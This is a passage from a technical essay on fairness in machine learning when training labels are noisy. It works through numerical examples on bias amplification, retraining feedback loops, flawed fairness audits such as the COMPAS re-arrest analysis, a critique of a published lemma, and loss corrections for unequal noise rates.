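The comparison with separate models suits a developer deciding whether to pool the groups' data, but it doesn't detect errors that both the separate and joint models learn. If 20% of women's heart attacks are missing from the records, a model trained only on women has the same raised cut-off as a joint model that can identify women from its inputs, so the comparison shows little or no amplification. A small group's separate model may also be inaccurate because it had too little data, which makes pooling look better than it is.

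For qualified applicants, the true positive rate matters most because it is their chance of being accepted. Chen and colleagues measured it in their Adult experiments. The rate leaves out unqualified people, who may suffer from a loan they can't repay, and measuring it requires true labels for at least a sample. It is still the best choice when the concern is unequal label noise. In the loan example, the gap in true positive rates is 100 points, while the acceptance rates change by 12.5 points or less.

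### A theory for ridge regression

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), Subramonian, Bell and colleagues worked out Bell and Sagun's comparison mathematically for ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ means stronger regularisation.

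Each person has d features, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread depends on the group. The true value is a weighted sum of the features, and the recorded value adds random noise with mean zero and variance σ₁² in group 1 or σ₂² in group 2. The groups may also differ in size and in their true weights. Let R₁ and R₂ be a model's average squared errors in the two groups, measured against the true values. With f for the joint model and f₁ and f₂ for the separate ones, the measure is

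ADD = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|,

short for "amplification of difficulty disparity". The model amplifies if ADD is above 1.

The theory gives these errors in the limit where the numbers of records and features grow in proportion. In general this means solving a system of equations numerically, but one case is simple. Without regularisation, and with fewer features than records, a separate model for group s has an error of

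σₛ²φₛ/(1 − φₛ),

where φₛ is the number of features divided by the group's number of records. The error is proportional to the noise variance and rises steeply as the group gets smaller. With 100 features, it is σ²/8 for a group with 900 records and σ² for one with 200.

Now suppose two groups of 500 have the same true weights and the same distribution of features, but noise variances of 1 and 5. With 100 features, the separate models have errors of 0.25 and 1.25. The joint model is trained on twice as many records, with an average noise variance of 3, so its error is 0.33 in both groups. ADD is zero, the strongest dampening possible, but the group with less noise has a higher error than it had with its own model.

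If the features are distributed differently, the result can reverse. Subramonian and colleagues analyse equally large groups in which group 1's variation is concentrated in fewer features. Without regularisation, ADD approaches c/|c − 1|, where c is the noise ratio σ₂²/σ₁². This is 0.11 when c is 0.1, 1 when c is 0.5, and 2 when c is 2. At c = 1 it is infinite, because the separate models have equal errors and the denominator is zero. In their derivation, all of this amplification occurs because pooling reduces group 1's error to zero while leaving group 2's unchanged.

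To study model size, the theory first compresses the features into m random combinations, a rough approximation of a neural network with m units. If there are enough features, the errors of a nearly unregularised model peak when m is close to the number of training records. With 400 records split equally between two groups, the peak is at m = 200 for the separate models and m = 400 for the joint one. ADD is therefore low around m = 200 and high around m = 400, so it partly measures where these peaks fall.

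Strong regularisation brings ADD close to 1. As the penalty weakens, models with more parameters than records generally amplify the disparity more, while smaller models dampen it more. A larger model does not always help a minority group. In simulations where 90% of the records came from one group and some features varied only in the smaller group, the smaller group's error could stay higher at any model size.

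The simulations matched the theory closely with only 400 records, but they mainly confirm the mathematics because the simulated data satisfied the theory's assumptions. A more demanding test used images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green at random, which a network classified as 0–4 or 5–9. The researchers flipped 5% of the red training labels and 25% of the green ones. Over ten runs, the gap between the colours was small with a joint network and much larger with separate ones, as the theory predicts for groups that differ only in noise.

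Bell and Sagun's experiments fit the theory less well. In the theory, longer training counts as weaker regularisation, so amplification in a large model should grow as training continues. For ResNet-18, the ratio instead peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then fell to just above 1. Changing the penalty on squared weights had almost no effect.

### What carries over to classification

The theory leaves out the mechanism that caused the harm in the loan example. It assumes noise that averages to zero, which only makes the fitted weights less certain, and this effect disappears with enough records. The flipped labels in the loan example weakened the effect of a steady job in the majority's records. In the theory's terms, the two groups then have different true weights, and more data does not remove that difference.

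The difference between the loan example and the digit experiment comes from base rates, not squared error. Ordinary linear regression on the loan records, with the same three weights, gives a qualified minority borrower a score of 0.34, so the lender would still refuse the loan. The loan example needs a low base rate in the group with cleaner labels. The digit experiment also used flipped labels, but about half the digits of each colour were positive.

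The point about small samples carries over to classifiers, since noisy labels make their weights less certain too. The formula c/|c − 1| does not apply because it compares squared errors, whereas a classifier makes decisions using a cut-off, so a small change in the score may alter no decisions or all 125.

### Growth through retraining

A disparity can also grow over several rounds of training if each model's outputs become training data for the next. Retraining need not amplify the disparity in the usual sense, however. Suppose the lender in the loan example uses its own decisions as the new labels. The next model learns from records in which every qualified majority borrower is positive and every minority borrower is negative. It reproduces those labels exactly and rejects the same 125 people. The gap in acceptances stays at 25 points, but the recorded gap is now also 25 points because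 the lender's decisions have replaced the minority labels that were correct. Comparing acceptances with the recorded labels therefore no longer reveals the error.

Real lenders more often see repayment only from the applicants they accept, which is the problem *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) addresses. The lender in the example would then get no new repayment records from the minority. Rejected groups may also stop applying, as *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes that overall accuracy can improve as a badly served group shrinks. If half the minority borrowers stopped applying, the lender's accuracy would rise from 98.75% to 99.3%.

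In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated chains of classifiers, each trained on the previous one's labels, and found that this alone could harm minorities. When the images also came from a chain of generative models, accuracy on a face dataset fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured such growth in a small language model trained repeatedly on biographies it had written. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three examples. After each round, the model read real biographies and chose each person's profession from two options. The score below averages the squared gaps in true positive rates between men and women over 28 professions, so lower is better.

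| Round of training on its own text | Continuing real openings | Writing from examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

In the first version, accuracy was slightly higher in round 4 than at the start, so tracking accuracy would not have revealed the wider gap. In the second version, the gap closed again while accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. The initial training on human text had already raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first round of synthetic text did. These models were trained on text they had generated, not on their own decisions, so the figures are only indirect evidence about lending or hiring.

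Retraining can also make a classifier accept too many applicants. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, model applicants who improve their features to meet the latest rule, while the institution uses its latest classifier to label most new records. They prove that if each new classifier fits its training data perfectly, the acceptance rate rises every round. With few enough human labels, the classifier ends up accepting everyone, even though the share of qualified applicants may be falling. If this happened in both groups, the gaps in acceptance rates and true positive rates would vanish, because both rates would be 100% in each group.

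## Measuring and enforcing fairness when the labels are faulty

An auditor who checks a lender for discrimination usually has only the recorded labels, which can make an unfair rule look better than a fair one. In the loan example, 4,050 majority borrowers have a positive record after the flips, but only 1,350 of them are qualified. The perfect rule accepts only 1,350 of these 4,050 borrowers, so its recorded true positive rate is 33% in the majority, compared with 100% in the minority, whose labels are correct.

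| Rule | Recorded rate, majority | Recorded rate, minority | Recorded gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everybody with a steady job | 33% | 100% | 67 points | 0 points |
| Fitted logistic regression | 33% | 0% | 33 points | 100 points |

An auditor who preferred the smaller recorded gap would choose the rule that rejects every qualified member of the minority.

### From real rates to recorded rates

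Suppose that, within a group, the chance of a label error depends only on the true label. The people with a positive record are then a mixture. Some are truly positive, and the classifier accepts them at its real true positive rate. The rest are truly negative, and it accepts them at its real false positive rate. If w is the chance that a recorded positive is truly negative,

recorded true positive rate = (1 − w) × real true positive rate + w × real false positive rate.

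In the same way, if v is the chance that a recorded negative is truly positive,

recorded false positive rate = (1 − v) × real false positive rate + v × real true positive rate.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove both equations. The value of w depends on the flip rates a and b and on the group's base rate π:

w = b(1 − π) / [b(1 − π) + (1 − a)π].

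If a classifier accepts 900 of 1,000 qualified people and 100 of 1,000 unqualified people, its actual true positive rate is 0.9 and its actual false positive rate is 0.1. If 30% of the labels flip in each direction, 700 qualified and 300 unqualified people are recorded as qualified. The classifier accepts 630 of the qualified people and 30 of the unqualified people in this group, so the recorded true positive rate is 0.66. Of the 1,000 people recorded as unqualified, it accepts 270 who are qualified and 70 who are not, so the recorded false positive rate is 0.34.

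With other base rates, the same classifier and the same noise give very different results.

| Base rate | Recorded positives that are truly negative | Recorded true positive rate | Recorded false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 79% | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Even when two groups have equally noisy labels and receive equally good treatment, an audit can report a 40-point gap between them.

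Somebody who knows a and b can undo the distortion. If T and F are the recorded rates and q is the share of the group with a positive record, the real true positive rate is

T + (T − F) × b(1 − q) / [π(1 − a − b)].

In the balanced example, this is 0.66 + 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.9. The base rate π need not be known separately, because it equals (q − b)/(1 − a − b).

When b is zero, the second term vanishes, and an audit gets the true positive rate right even if the records miss most of a group's positives. It still gets the false positive rate wrong. The true positive rate is right only if the missed positives are a random sample of the group's positives. In the first section's example, a bank reported a true positive rate of 62.5% instead of 50% because all the wrongly recorded repayers were people its classifier had refused.

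### A mistaken formula

Wang and colleagues use a different relation in their Lemma 1, in which the real true positive rate equals (1 − a) times the recorded true positive rate plus a times the recorded false positive rate. In the balanced example, where the real true positive rate is 0.9, this gives 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.564, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.66.

One step of the proof wrongly assumes that, given a person's recorded label, the classifier's decision is independent of their true label. Wang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the classifier learned only from recorded labels. But it bases its decisions on features, which carry information about the true label that the recorded label lacks. In the example, among people with a positive recorded label, the classifier accepts 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified. The assumption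 would hold for a model that had memorised its training labels and was tested on the same people.

An example in the same paper contradicts the lemma. In a group of 600 people, half are truly positive and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The paper correctly counts that the classifier accepts 200 of the 300 truly positive people, a rate of about 0.67, but the lemma would give 0.42. The version published at the FAccT conference in 2021 still contains the lemma, with the same proof.

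Two of the three theorems that accompany the lemma concern equalised odds, which requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

| Theorem | Claim | With the correct relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If one of two identical groups has two-way noise, forcing equal recorded true positive rates makes the classifier uninformative for the clean group | True if the classifier has the same real rates in both groups |
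| 2 | If noise rates are equal, equalised odds on the records gives equal real true positive rates | True if base rates are equal too |
| 3 | If noise rates differ, equalised odds on the records leaves real gaps proportional to the differences in flip rates, and real equalised odds is impossible | The formula is wrong; the impossibility holds if base rates are equal |

The following example contradicts Theorem 2. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped in both groups, and the groups' true base rates are 50% and 20%. If a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in both groups when measured against the recorded labels, its actual true positive rate is 0.475 in the first group and 0.63 in the second.

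The formula in Theorem 3 fails badly for under-recording. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%, but one has clean labels and the other loses 30% of its positives. In each group, the recorded true positive rate is 0.8 and the recorded false positive rate is 0.3. The theorem predicts a real gap of 15 points in true positive rates and none in false positive rates, whereas the correct relation gives a 15-point gap in false positive rates and none in true positive rates.

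Real equalised odds is also possible when noise rates differ, provided differences in base rates compensate. A group with a base rate of 40%, 56.25% of its positives missed and 12.5% of its negatives recorded as positive has w = v = 0.3, the same as the balanced group with 30% flips. A classifier with the same real true and false positive rates in both groups would therefore have the same recorded rates too. Such a match would be a coincidence and should not be relied on. One of Wang and colleagues' remarks also still holds. For given noise and base rates, the real gap grows with the difference between the recorded true and false positive rates, so a more accurate classifier can leave a larger gap.

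### Forcing equal true positive rates

Theorem 1 is the basis of the warning that a fairness rule can harm the group with correct labels. Wang and colleagues' proof, in an appendix, assumes that the classifier has the same real true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) in both groups. Measured against the recorded labels, the clean group's true-positive rate is TPR and the noisy group's is (1 − w)TPR + w·FPR, where w is the share of the noisy group's recorded positives that are really negatives. These can be equal only if w(TPR − FPR) is zero, so the classifier must accept qualified and unqualified people equally often. If the rule tolerates a small gap, the classifier can still favor qualified people slightly. With w at 0.3 and a tolerance of 2 points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 6.7 points.

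A classifier that treats the groups differently has more options. Suppose the groups are equally large, half of each is qualified, the features reveal the true label, and 30% of one group's labels flip. The perfect rule has a recorded true positive rate of 70% in the noisy group. Equalising the groups' recorded true positive rates with the fewest recorded errors means rejecting a random 30% of the qualified people in the clean group. The classifier stays informative, but these people are rejected because of errors in the other group's records. In the loan example, the same requirement would make an error-minimising lender refuse 83 of the 125 qualified minority borrowers.

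Wang and colleagues also illustrate the harm with a table of counts. A group of 100 people has clean labels, and in a group of 400, 70% of the true negatives are recorded as positive. They mistakenly present a rule with equal recorded rates of 50% as the best one that meets the constraint. That rule makes 250 errors on the 500 recorded labels, while accepting everybody also meets the constraint and makes only 110. Their conclusion still holds, because either rule is right about only half of the clean group, and an unconstrained rule would be right about everyone in it.

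In a test on real data, 30% of the women's labels in the Adult dataset were flipped and the men's were left unchanged. One classifier was trained without a fairness rule, and another was required to have equal true positive rates for women and men.

| | Men, no rule | Men, with rule | Women, no rule | Women, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 92.40% | 98.26% | 97.12% | 96.44% |
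| False positive rate | 46.81% | 84.32% | 53.35% | 78.11% |
| Accuracy | 80.39% | 72.97% | 91.62% | 88.32% |

The paper does not state which class is positive, but it can be inferred from the figures that low earners are. Accuracy is π × TPR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR), where π is the share of people in the positive class. Solving for π gives 69% for men and 89% for women, which are the shares with low incomes. A "true positive" here is therefore a low earner correctly labeled "low", the reverse of the convention in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The results look worse for high earners than the accuracy figures suggest. The share of high earners whom the classifier found fell from 53% to 16% among men and from 47% to 22% among women. For women, the constrained classifier was slightly less accurate than a rule that predicts "low" for everybody.

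Theorem 1 probably does not explain this. Most women have low incomes, so only about 5% of the women recorded as "low" are really high earners, and the theorem's mechanism is weak when w is so small. By the correct relation, the women's recorded true positive rate would be 94.9% without the rule and 95.5% with it, compared with 92.4% and 98.3% for men. The recorded gap changed direction but did not shrink. The men's loss of accuracy is real, but something in the training other than the theorem's mechanism probably contributed to it.

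In another experiment, Wang and colleagues required equalised odds to within 2 points and varied the noise in the women's labels. They used the original labels for testing.

| Noise in women's labels | Largest real gap between men and women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 points | 83.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.91 points | 83.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.83 points | 82.1% |
| 0.3 | 7.23 points | 81.4% |
| 0.4 | 5.14 points | 79.6% |

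Even 10% noise raised the real gap well above the tolerance. But these classifiers also seem to have missed the requirement on the recorded labels. At 10% noise, almost half of the women recorded as high earners are really low earners. A classifier with 83% accuracy and real gaps below 4 points would show a recorded gap of at least 8 points. When both sexes had noisy labels, at different rates, the real gap was 8.4 points and accuracy fell to 76.1%, about the same as predicting "low" for everybody.

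Wang and colleagues propose corrected training losses to prevent such harm, but the fairness constraints that go with them rest on Lemma 1.

### When a fairness rule finds the right classifier

Blum and Stangl prove that enforcing equal opportunity (equal true positive rates across groups) on faulty labels can lead a learner to the most accurate classifier, which it would otherwise miss.

In a hypothetical population, group A has 7,500 people and group B has 2,500. In each group, the best possible rule accepts half of the people and misclassifies 20%, because outcomes are partly unpredictable. Group A's labels are correct, but half of the true positives in group B are recorded as negative. Of the 1,250 people in group B whom the best rule accepts, 1,000 are truly positive but only 500 are recorded as positive, so a learner that minimizes errors against the recorded labels would reject all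 1,250.

| Rule | Errors on recorded labels | Recorded true positive rate, A | Recorded true positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 2,375 | 80% | 80% |
| Best rule in A, reject all of B | 2,125 | 80% | 0% |
| Reject everybody | 4,375 | 0% | 0% |
| Accept everybody | 5,625 | 100% | 100% |

Without a fairness rule, the learner picks the rule in the second row. Equal opportunity excludes that rule, since rejecting all of group B would mean rejecting all of group A too, which would add thousands of errors. Of the remaining rules, the best one has the fewest recorded errors.

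With label errors only, this works whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2u) + r[(1 − u)(1 − 2a) − u] > 0,

where r is group B's share of the population, u is the best rule's error on the true labels, and a is the share of group B's positives that the records miss. In the example, the left side is 0.4. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and u is below one third, the condition holds for any a below 1. That guarantee assumes unlimited data, though. If the records missed 99% of the positives in the example, group B would have about a dozen recorded positives, far too few to estimate its true positive rate.

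The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The only label errors are missed positives in group B, and they strike its positives at random.
- The best rule accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, which makes the base rates equal.
- The classifier can use group membership or infer it from the features.

Sharma and Deshpande show that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for recovery. They also let the unpredictability of outcomes vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half, provided the base rates stay equal.

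The direction of the label errors matters more than whether the noise is uniform across groups. Wang and colleagues explain the disagreement by uniformity, saying that fairness rules help when noise is uniform and can do harm when it is not, but equal opportunity helps in Blum and Stangl's setting, where noise affects only one group. There, some positives are recorded as negatives, which leaves the recorded true positive rate correct, so equal opportunity constrains the right quantity. If half of group B's true negatives were recorded as positives instead, the best classifier's recorded true positive rate would be 60% in group B and 80% in group A, which would violate equal opportunity.

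A stricter fairness rule can also forbid the right classifier. In the original example, the best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, because many of group B's recorded negatives are really positive. Equalised odds requires these rates to be equal, so it excludes the best rule. Blum and Stangl report that demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, also fails, but their counterexample involves people missing from the data. When only labels are wrong, the best rule in this example still accepts half of each group, and demographic parity would find it. Sharma and Deshpande give the exact conditions under which demographic parity finds the best rule.

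Blum and Stangl's other remedy is to increase the weight of group B's recorded positives until both groups have the same weighted share of positives, which takes a weight of 3 in the example. Reweighting also leads to the best rule, but it can fail when records are missing as well as wrong.

The assumption of equal base rates is the hardest of these to check because the analyst doesn't have the true labels. Blum and Stangl give the example of crimes that two groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption is clearly wrong for incomes in the Adult dataset.

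### Re-arrest as a record of reoffending

Risk scores such as COMPAS estimate the chance of reoffending, but developers train and test them on re-arrests. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) ask how much unrecorded offending would be enough to change the result of a fairness audit. The positive class is reoffending, so a false positive is someone classified as high risk who does not reoffend.

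Fogliato and colleagues call people who reoffend without being arrested hidden recidivists. To keep the analysis simple, they assume there are no false arrests and the records are complete for black defendants, so their one parameter measures the extra hidden offending among white defendants. Without assuming who the hidden recidivists are, they calculate the best and worst cases, in which the score classifies all of them as high risk or all of them as low risk.

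Fogliato and colleagues apply this to the COMPAS risk score, which the news organisation ProPublica criticised in 2016 for having a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for black defendants than for white defendants. The score's defenders replied that it satisfied predictive parity, meaning that people classified as high risk were re-arrested about equally often in both groups. For white defendants, the recorded false positive rate was 23% and the false negative rate 48%. If 39% of them were re-arrested, their formulas give the following ranges.

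| White defendants | Recorded | With 1 in 100 a hidden recidivist | With 12 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 22–23% | 4–29% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 47–49% | 37–60% |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 59% | 59–62% | 59–94% |

Of these verdicts, the one on predictive parity is the easiest to overturn. If predictive parity holds exactly for re-arrest, a single hidden recidivist in the high-risk category means that it fails for reoffending. The error can only go in one direction, with white defendants classified as high risk reoffending more often than black defendants with the same classification. The score would then be harsher on black defendants than it seemed.

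The finding of unequal error rates is more robust. Fogliato and colleagues chose 12 in 100 because it makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Even then, most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists make the disparities larger, and none makes both error rates equal between the groups. If the hidden recidivists had the same scores as the recorded ones, for example, the false negative rate for white defendants would stay at 48% and their false positive rate would fall to about 16%, further below the rate for black defendants. Some commentators had argued that unequal error rates merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending, but the disparities should then disappear when those rates are equal.

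Fogliato and colleagues prove that, given the recorded rates, the two disparities cannot both be smaller than they look. They consider it unlikely that the true white false negative rate is lower than the recorded one, since that would require the score to flag a larger share of hidden recidivists than of recorded ones.

The number of hidden recidivists depends on the type of crime. According to evidence that Fogliato and colleagues cite, unequal enforcement has little effect on arrests for violence. Its effect is largest for drug offences, where white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs but less than half as likely to be arrested. An audit based on violent re-arrest is therefore more credible than one based on all re-arrests.

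*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to other fairness measures and other faults in the data. Its software takes the recorded results and a limit on how biased the data might be, and searches for the highest and lowest values that a fairness measure could really have. In tests of three types of classifier on 14 standard datasets, realistic amounts of bias often gave ranges so wide that the audit was uninformative. By the paper's count, 69% of the datasets use a questionable stand-in for the outcome of interest, and every dataset has at least one of the three faults studied.

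Demographic parity was the measure most robust to label errors, and predictive parity was the least robust. Demographic parity compares acceptance rates, which label errors cannot distort. But equal acceptance rates can hide a classifier's errors, as in the previous section, so this robustness is a weaker reason to use demographic parity than it seems.

These problems can be hard to detect from accuracy alone. Jackson and colleagues tested 22 models on 15 datasets after adding label errors concentrated in one subgroup and more common in one direction. With 30% noise of this kind in an unemployment dataset, one neural network's performance appeared stable while its predictive parity gap grew by 700%. A relative increase can exaggerate a change from a very small gap, but a developer who checked only overall performance would have missed it.

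### Scores that mean different things in different groups

Many institutions use a score directly instead of turning it into a yes-or-no decision. A doctor may treat a patient with a 30% risk differently from one with a 10% risk, so the score should mean the same for everybody. A score satisfies group sufficiency if each value implies the same chance of a positive true label in every group. Calibration is slightly stricter because it also requires the score to equal that chance. If a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 40% risk for both men and women, the score is sufficient but not calibrated, and one conversion table for all patients would correct it.

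A score that passes this test on recorded labels generally fails it on true labels when noise differs between groups, as Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*. They assume, as above, that errors depend only on the true label and the group. For yes-or-no labels, this follows from the first section's formula p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b), where q is now the chance of a positive record at a given score and p is the chance of a positive true label. A score that is sufficient on the records has the same q in both groups, but if the flip rates a and b differ between groups, the same q generally gives a different p. The difference is large with the flip rates from the first section's tables for borrowers.

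| Recorded chance of repayment at a given score | Real chance, group A (a = 5%, b = 5%) | Real chance, group B (a = 30%, b = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 40% | 39% | 54% |
| 60% | 61% | 85% |

If a lender set interest rates using this score, it would overcharge group B, and it would not detect the error by checking the score against its own files.

The theorem covers any number of classes and splits the real discrepancy for a group into two parts. One arises because the score is not sufficient on the recorded labels, and the other because the group's noise differs from the average noise. Making the score sufficient on the recorded labels removes only the first part. Zhang and colleagues calculate the average noise by weighting each group by its share of the population, which is strictly correct only if base rates are equal. Comparing the groups directly, as in the table, avoids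 this problem and leads to the same conclusion.

The result holds only "generally" because there are exceptions. With two-way noise at different rates, a recorded chance of exactly one half corresponds to a true chance of one half in every group, so people with that score are unaffected. In the table, the two groups would have the same true chance only at a recorded chance of 5%, where nobody repays. The theorem would not apply to a score that always fell on such a point, but that score would be useless because it would give everybody the same value.

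If noise rates are the same in every group, sufficiency on the records guarantees sufficiency on the true labels. Unlike the corresponding result for equalised odds, this result does not require equal base rates, because the base rate does not appear in the formula for p. An institution that knows its records are equally noisy across groups can therefore trust this test more than a comparison of true positive rates.

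Ordinary training makes the problem likely. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model which fits its labels well tends to be sufficient with respect to those labels. When noise is unequal, a model that fits the recorded labels well therefore produces a score that is wrong about at least one group. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training to counteract this. Blum and Stangl also find that when a group's positive cases are missing from the data, requiring calibration can do more harm than using no fairness rule.

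Conversely, a score that means the same for every group can fail an audit. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing found that its risk tool appeared to overestimate risk for white offenders, and Fogliato and colleagues saw the same pattern in a score they built from the commission's data. Both comparisons used recorded outcomes. If white offenders are less likely to be arrested for the same offences, a score that predicted reoffending correctly would look too high for them. Lowering their scores to match the arrest records would then introduce a bias. Only separate evidence about unrecorded offences could show whether this explains the Pennsylvania results.

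## Correcting for unequal noise rates

If 12.5% of a group's records are positive, the group's true rate could be 12.5% with no errors, or 25% with half of the positives missed. The features can't distinguish these cases, because under-recording halves every member's chance of a positive record. A group with perfect records whose members were each half as likely to be positive would produce the same data.

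The records limit how high the noise rates can be. The chance of a positive record lies between b and 1 − a, so a can be at most one minus the highest share of positive records among any kind of person in the group. In the loan example, 60% of majority borrowers with a steady job have a positive record, so a is at most 0.4. But a could also be zero, because every record could be right and these borrowers could have a 60% chance of repaying. Zhang and colleagues state that noise rates cannot be estimated in general without further information or assumptions.

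### Where the noise rates can come from

The most reliable source of noise-rate estimates is an audit of a random sample in each group. Suppose a disease register misses half the cases in a group whose true rate is 25%, and contains no false positives. One in seven of the people it lists as healthy is actually ill. Testing 350 of them would find about 50 cases, giving an estimated miss rate of 50%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The hospital has to pay for those 350 tests, and then for another audit in the next group. Better labels can also cost more per item. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) describes a hate-speech dataset whose makers got more reliable labels by having people rate each post in eight respects instead of one.

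Repeated labels can replace an audit if their errors are independent. If two doctors see the same patients and each misses half of the sick ones, the second doctor will confirm only half of the first one's diagnoses, which reveals the miss rate. If the doctors also diagnose some healthy patients as sick, estimating both error rates takes three labels per person. But if both doctors overlook the same women, their errors are not independent, and their perfect agreement makes the miss rate appear to be zero.

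A third source is people whose true label is certain, called anchor points. If surgeons have confirmed a heart attack in 200 women and the files of 60 of them don't mention it, a is 30%. This method takes little effort where such cases exist, but they tend to be the obvious ones, so the estimate will probably be too low.

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, needs no new labels. It predicts each person's chance of a positive record, using a classifier trained on other people's records. It counts a person with a negative record as a missed positive if their predicted chance is above the average for recorded positives. It counts a person with a positive record as a false positive if their predicted chance is below the average for recorded negatives.

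For the majority in the loan example, an accurate model would predict 0.6 for people with a steady job and 0.4 for those without. The thresholds are 0.47 and 0.44, and the method flags exactly the 3,600 wrong records and recovers both noise rates. But if a steady job really gave a 60% chance of repaying and all the records were right, the method would flag the same records, all of them wrongly. It assumes that outcomes are easy to predict, and the data can't confirm this.

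### A corrected loss

Once a developer knows a and b for each group, the loss can be changed so that the label errors cancel out on average. Let ℓ(yes) and ℓ(no) be the ordinary loss for a person labelled positive and negative. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, a recorded positive costs

[(1 − b)ℓ(yes) − aℓ(no)] / (1 − a − b),

and a recorded negative costs

[(1 − a)ℓ(no) − bℓ(yes)] / (1 − a − b).

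(Their paper misprints the second denominator.)

For the majority in the loan example, where a and b are both 0.4, the corrected loss is 3ℓ(yes) − 2ℓ(no) for a recorded positive and 3ℓ(no) − 2ℓ(yes) for a recorded negative. Of the 2,250 qualified majority borrowers, 1,350 have a positive record and 900 a negative one. Their losses add up to (3 × 1,350 − 2 × 900)ℓ(yes) + (3 × 900 − 2 × 1,350)ℓ(no) = 2,250ℓ(yes), the same total as if all their labels were correct. The total for unqualified majority borrowers also matches the total under correct labels, and the minority keeps the ordinary loss because its labels are clean. The lender therefore fits the same model as on perfect records, and every decision is right.

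In any real sample, the noise cancels only approximately. For a qualified borrower with a score of 2, a probability of 0.88, the loss with a correct label is 0.13. At 40% noise, the corrected loss is −3.87 if the record is positive and 6.13 if it is negative. The expected loss is still 0.13, but each record's loss is far from it. When labels flip in both directions at rate f, the weight on the correct label averages 1, with a variance of f(1 − f)/(1 − 2f)². This variance is 0.14 at 10% noise, 0.44 at 20%, 6 at 40% and almost 25 at 45%.

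The loss also has no lower limit. For logistic regression, ℓ(no) equals ℓ(yes) plus the score, so 3ℓ(yes) − 2ℓ(no) keeps falling as the score rises. If slightly more than 1,350 qualified borrowers happen to keep their positive records, which is about as likely as not, the total loss can fall without limit, so the fit has no finite solution. Regularisation prevents this but flattens the fit somewhat.

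The rates need not be exact. If the lender believed that the majority's noise was 35% instead of 40%, the corrected loss would still lead to the right decisions. If it believed the noise was 30%, qualified minority borrowers would score 0.475 and the lender would reject them all. In experiments by Liu and Wang, where the flip rates depended on the true label, wrong rates often reduced accuracy only slightly but sometimes reduced it a lot. When 30% of negatives and 40% of positives were flipped in the Adult dataset, accuracy was 72.7% with estimated rates, 71.6% with no correction, and 52.7% with random rates that had the right sum.

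If a model fits each group's recorded probabilities well, a developer can more simply leave the loss unchanged and move the cut-off. A cut-off of t on the true probability corresponds to b + (1 − a − b)t on the recorded probability, where a is the share of the group's positives recorded as negative and b is the share of its negatives recorded as positive. For a group with a = 30% and b = 5%, a cut-off of 0.5 becomes 0.375. This method adds no variance to training, but it requires a different cut-off for each group.

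### Peer loss

Peer loss needs slightly less information. It compares a classifier's loss on a person's own record with its loss on a random pairing:

ℓ(prediction for person i, record of i) − αℓ(prediction for person j, record of k).

Here j and k are random members of the same group as i, and α sets the strength of the comparison. If α is 1, a classifier that predicts the same label for everyone gains nothing, because its predictions match the labels as often in random pairings as in the real ones. Wang and colleagues divide each group's peer loss by 1 − a − b, so the developer needs to know only the sum of the two rates.

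Suppose the loss counts mistakes and α is 1. In the loan example, the perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the majority's records and with 47.5% of random pairings, a difference of −0.075. Dividing by 0.2 gives −0.375, the same difference we would get with correct labels. Wang and colleagues prove that if half of each group is truly positive, the group-weighted loss on the records equals the true error minus one half, so ranking classifiers by this loss gives the correct order.

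This theorem applies to a loss that counts mistakes. Logistic loss behaves differently, and its results depend heavily on the choice of α. The paper's formula sets α to zero whenever a group has two-way noise. Group-weighted peer loss then becomes ordinary logistic regression in which each majority record counts five times, and the score of the qualified minority borrowers falls from 0.25 to 0.23. A larger α counteracts the flattening. The score is 0.28 at α = 0.3, the best value Wang and colleagues found for Adult, and 0.78 at α = 0.7, where all decisions are correct. At α = 1, the logistic version has no minimum.

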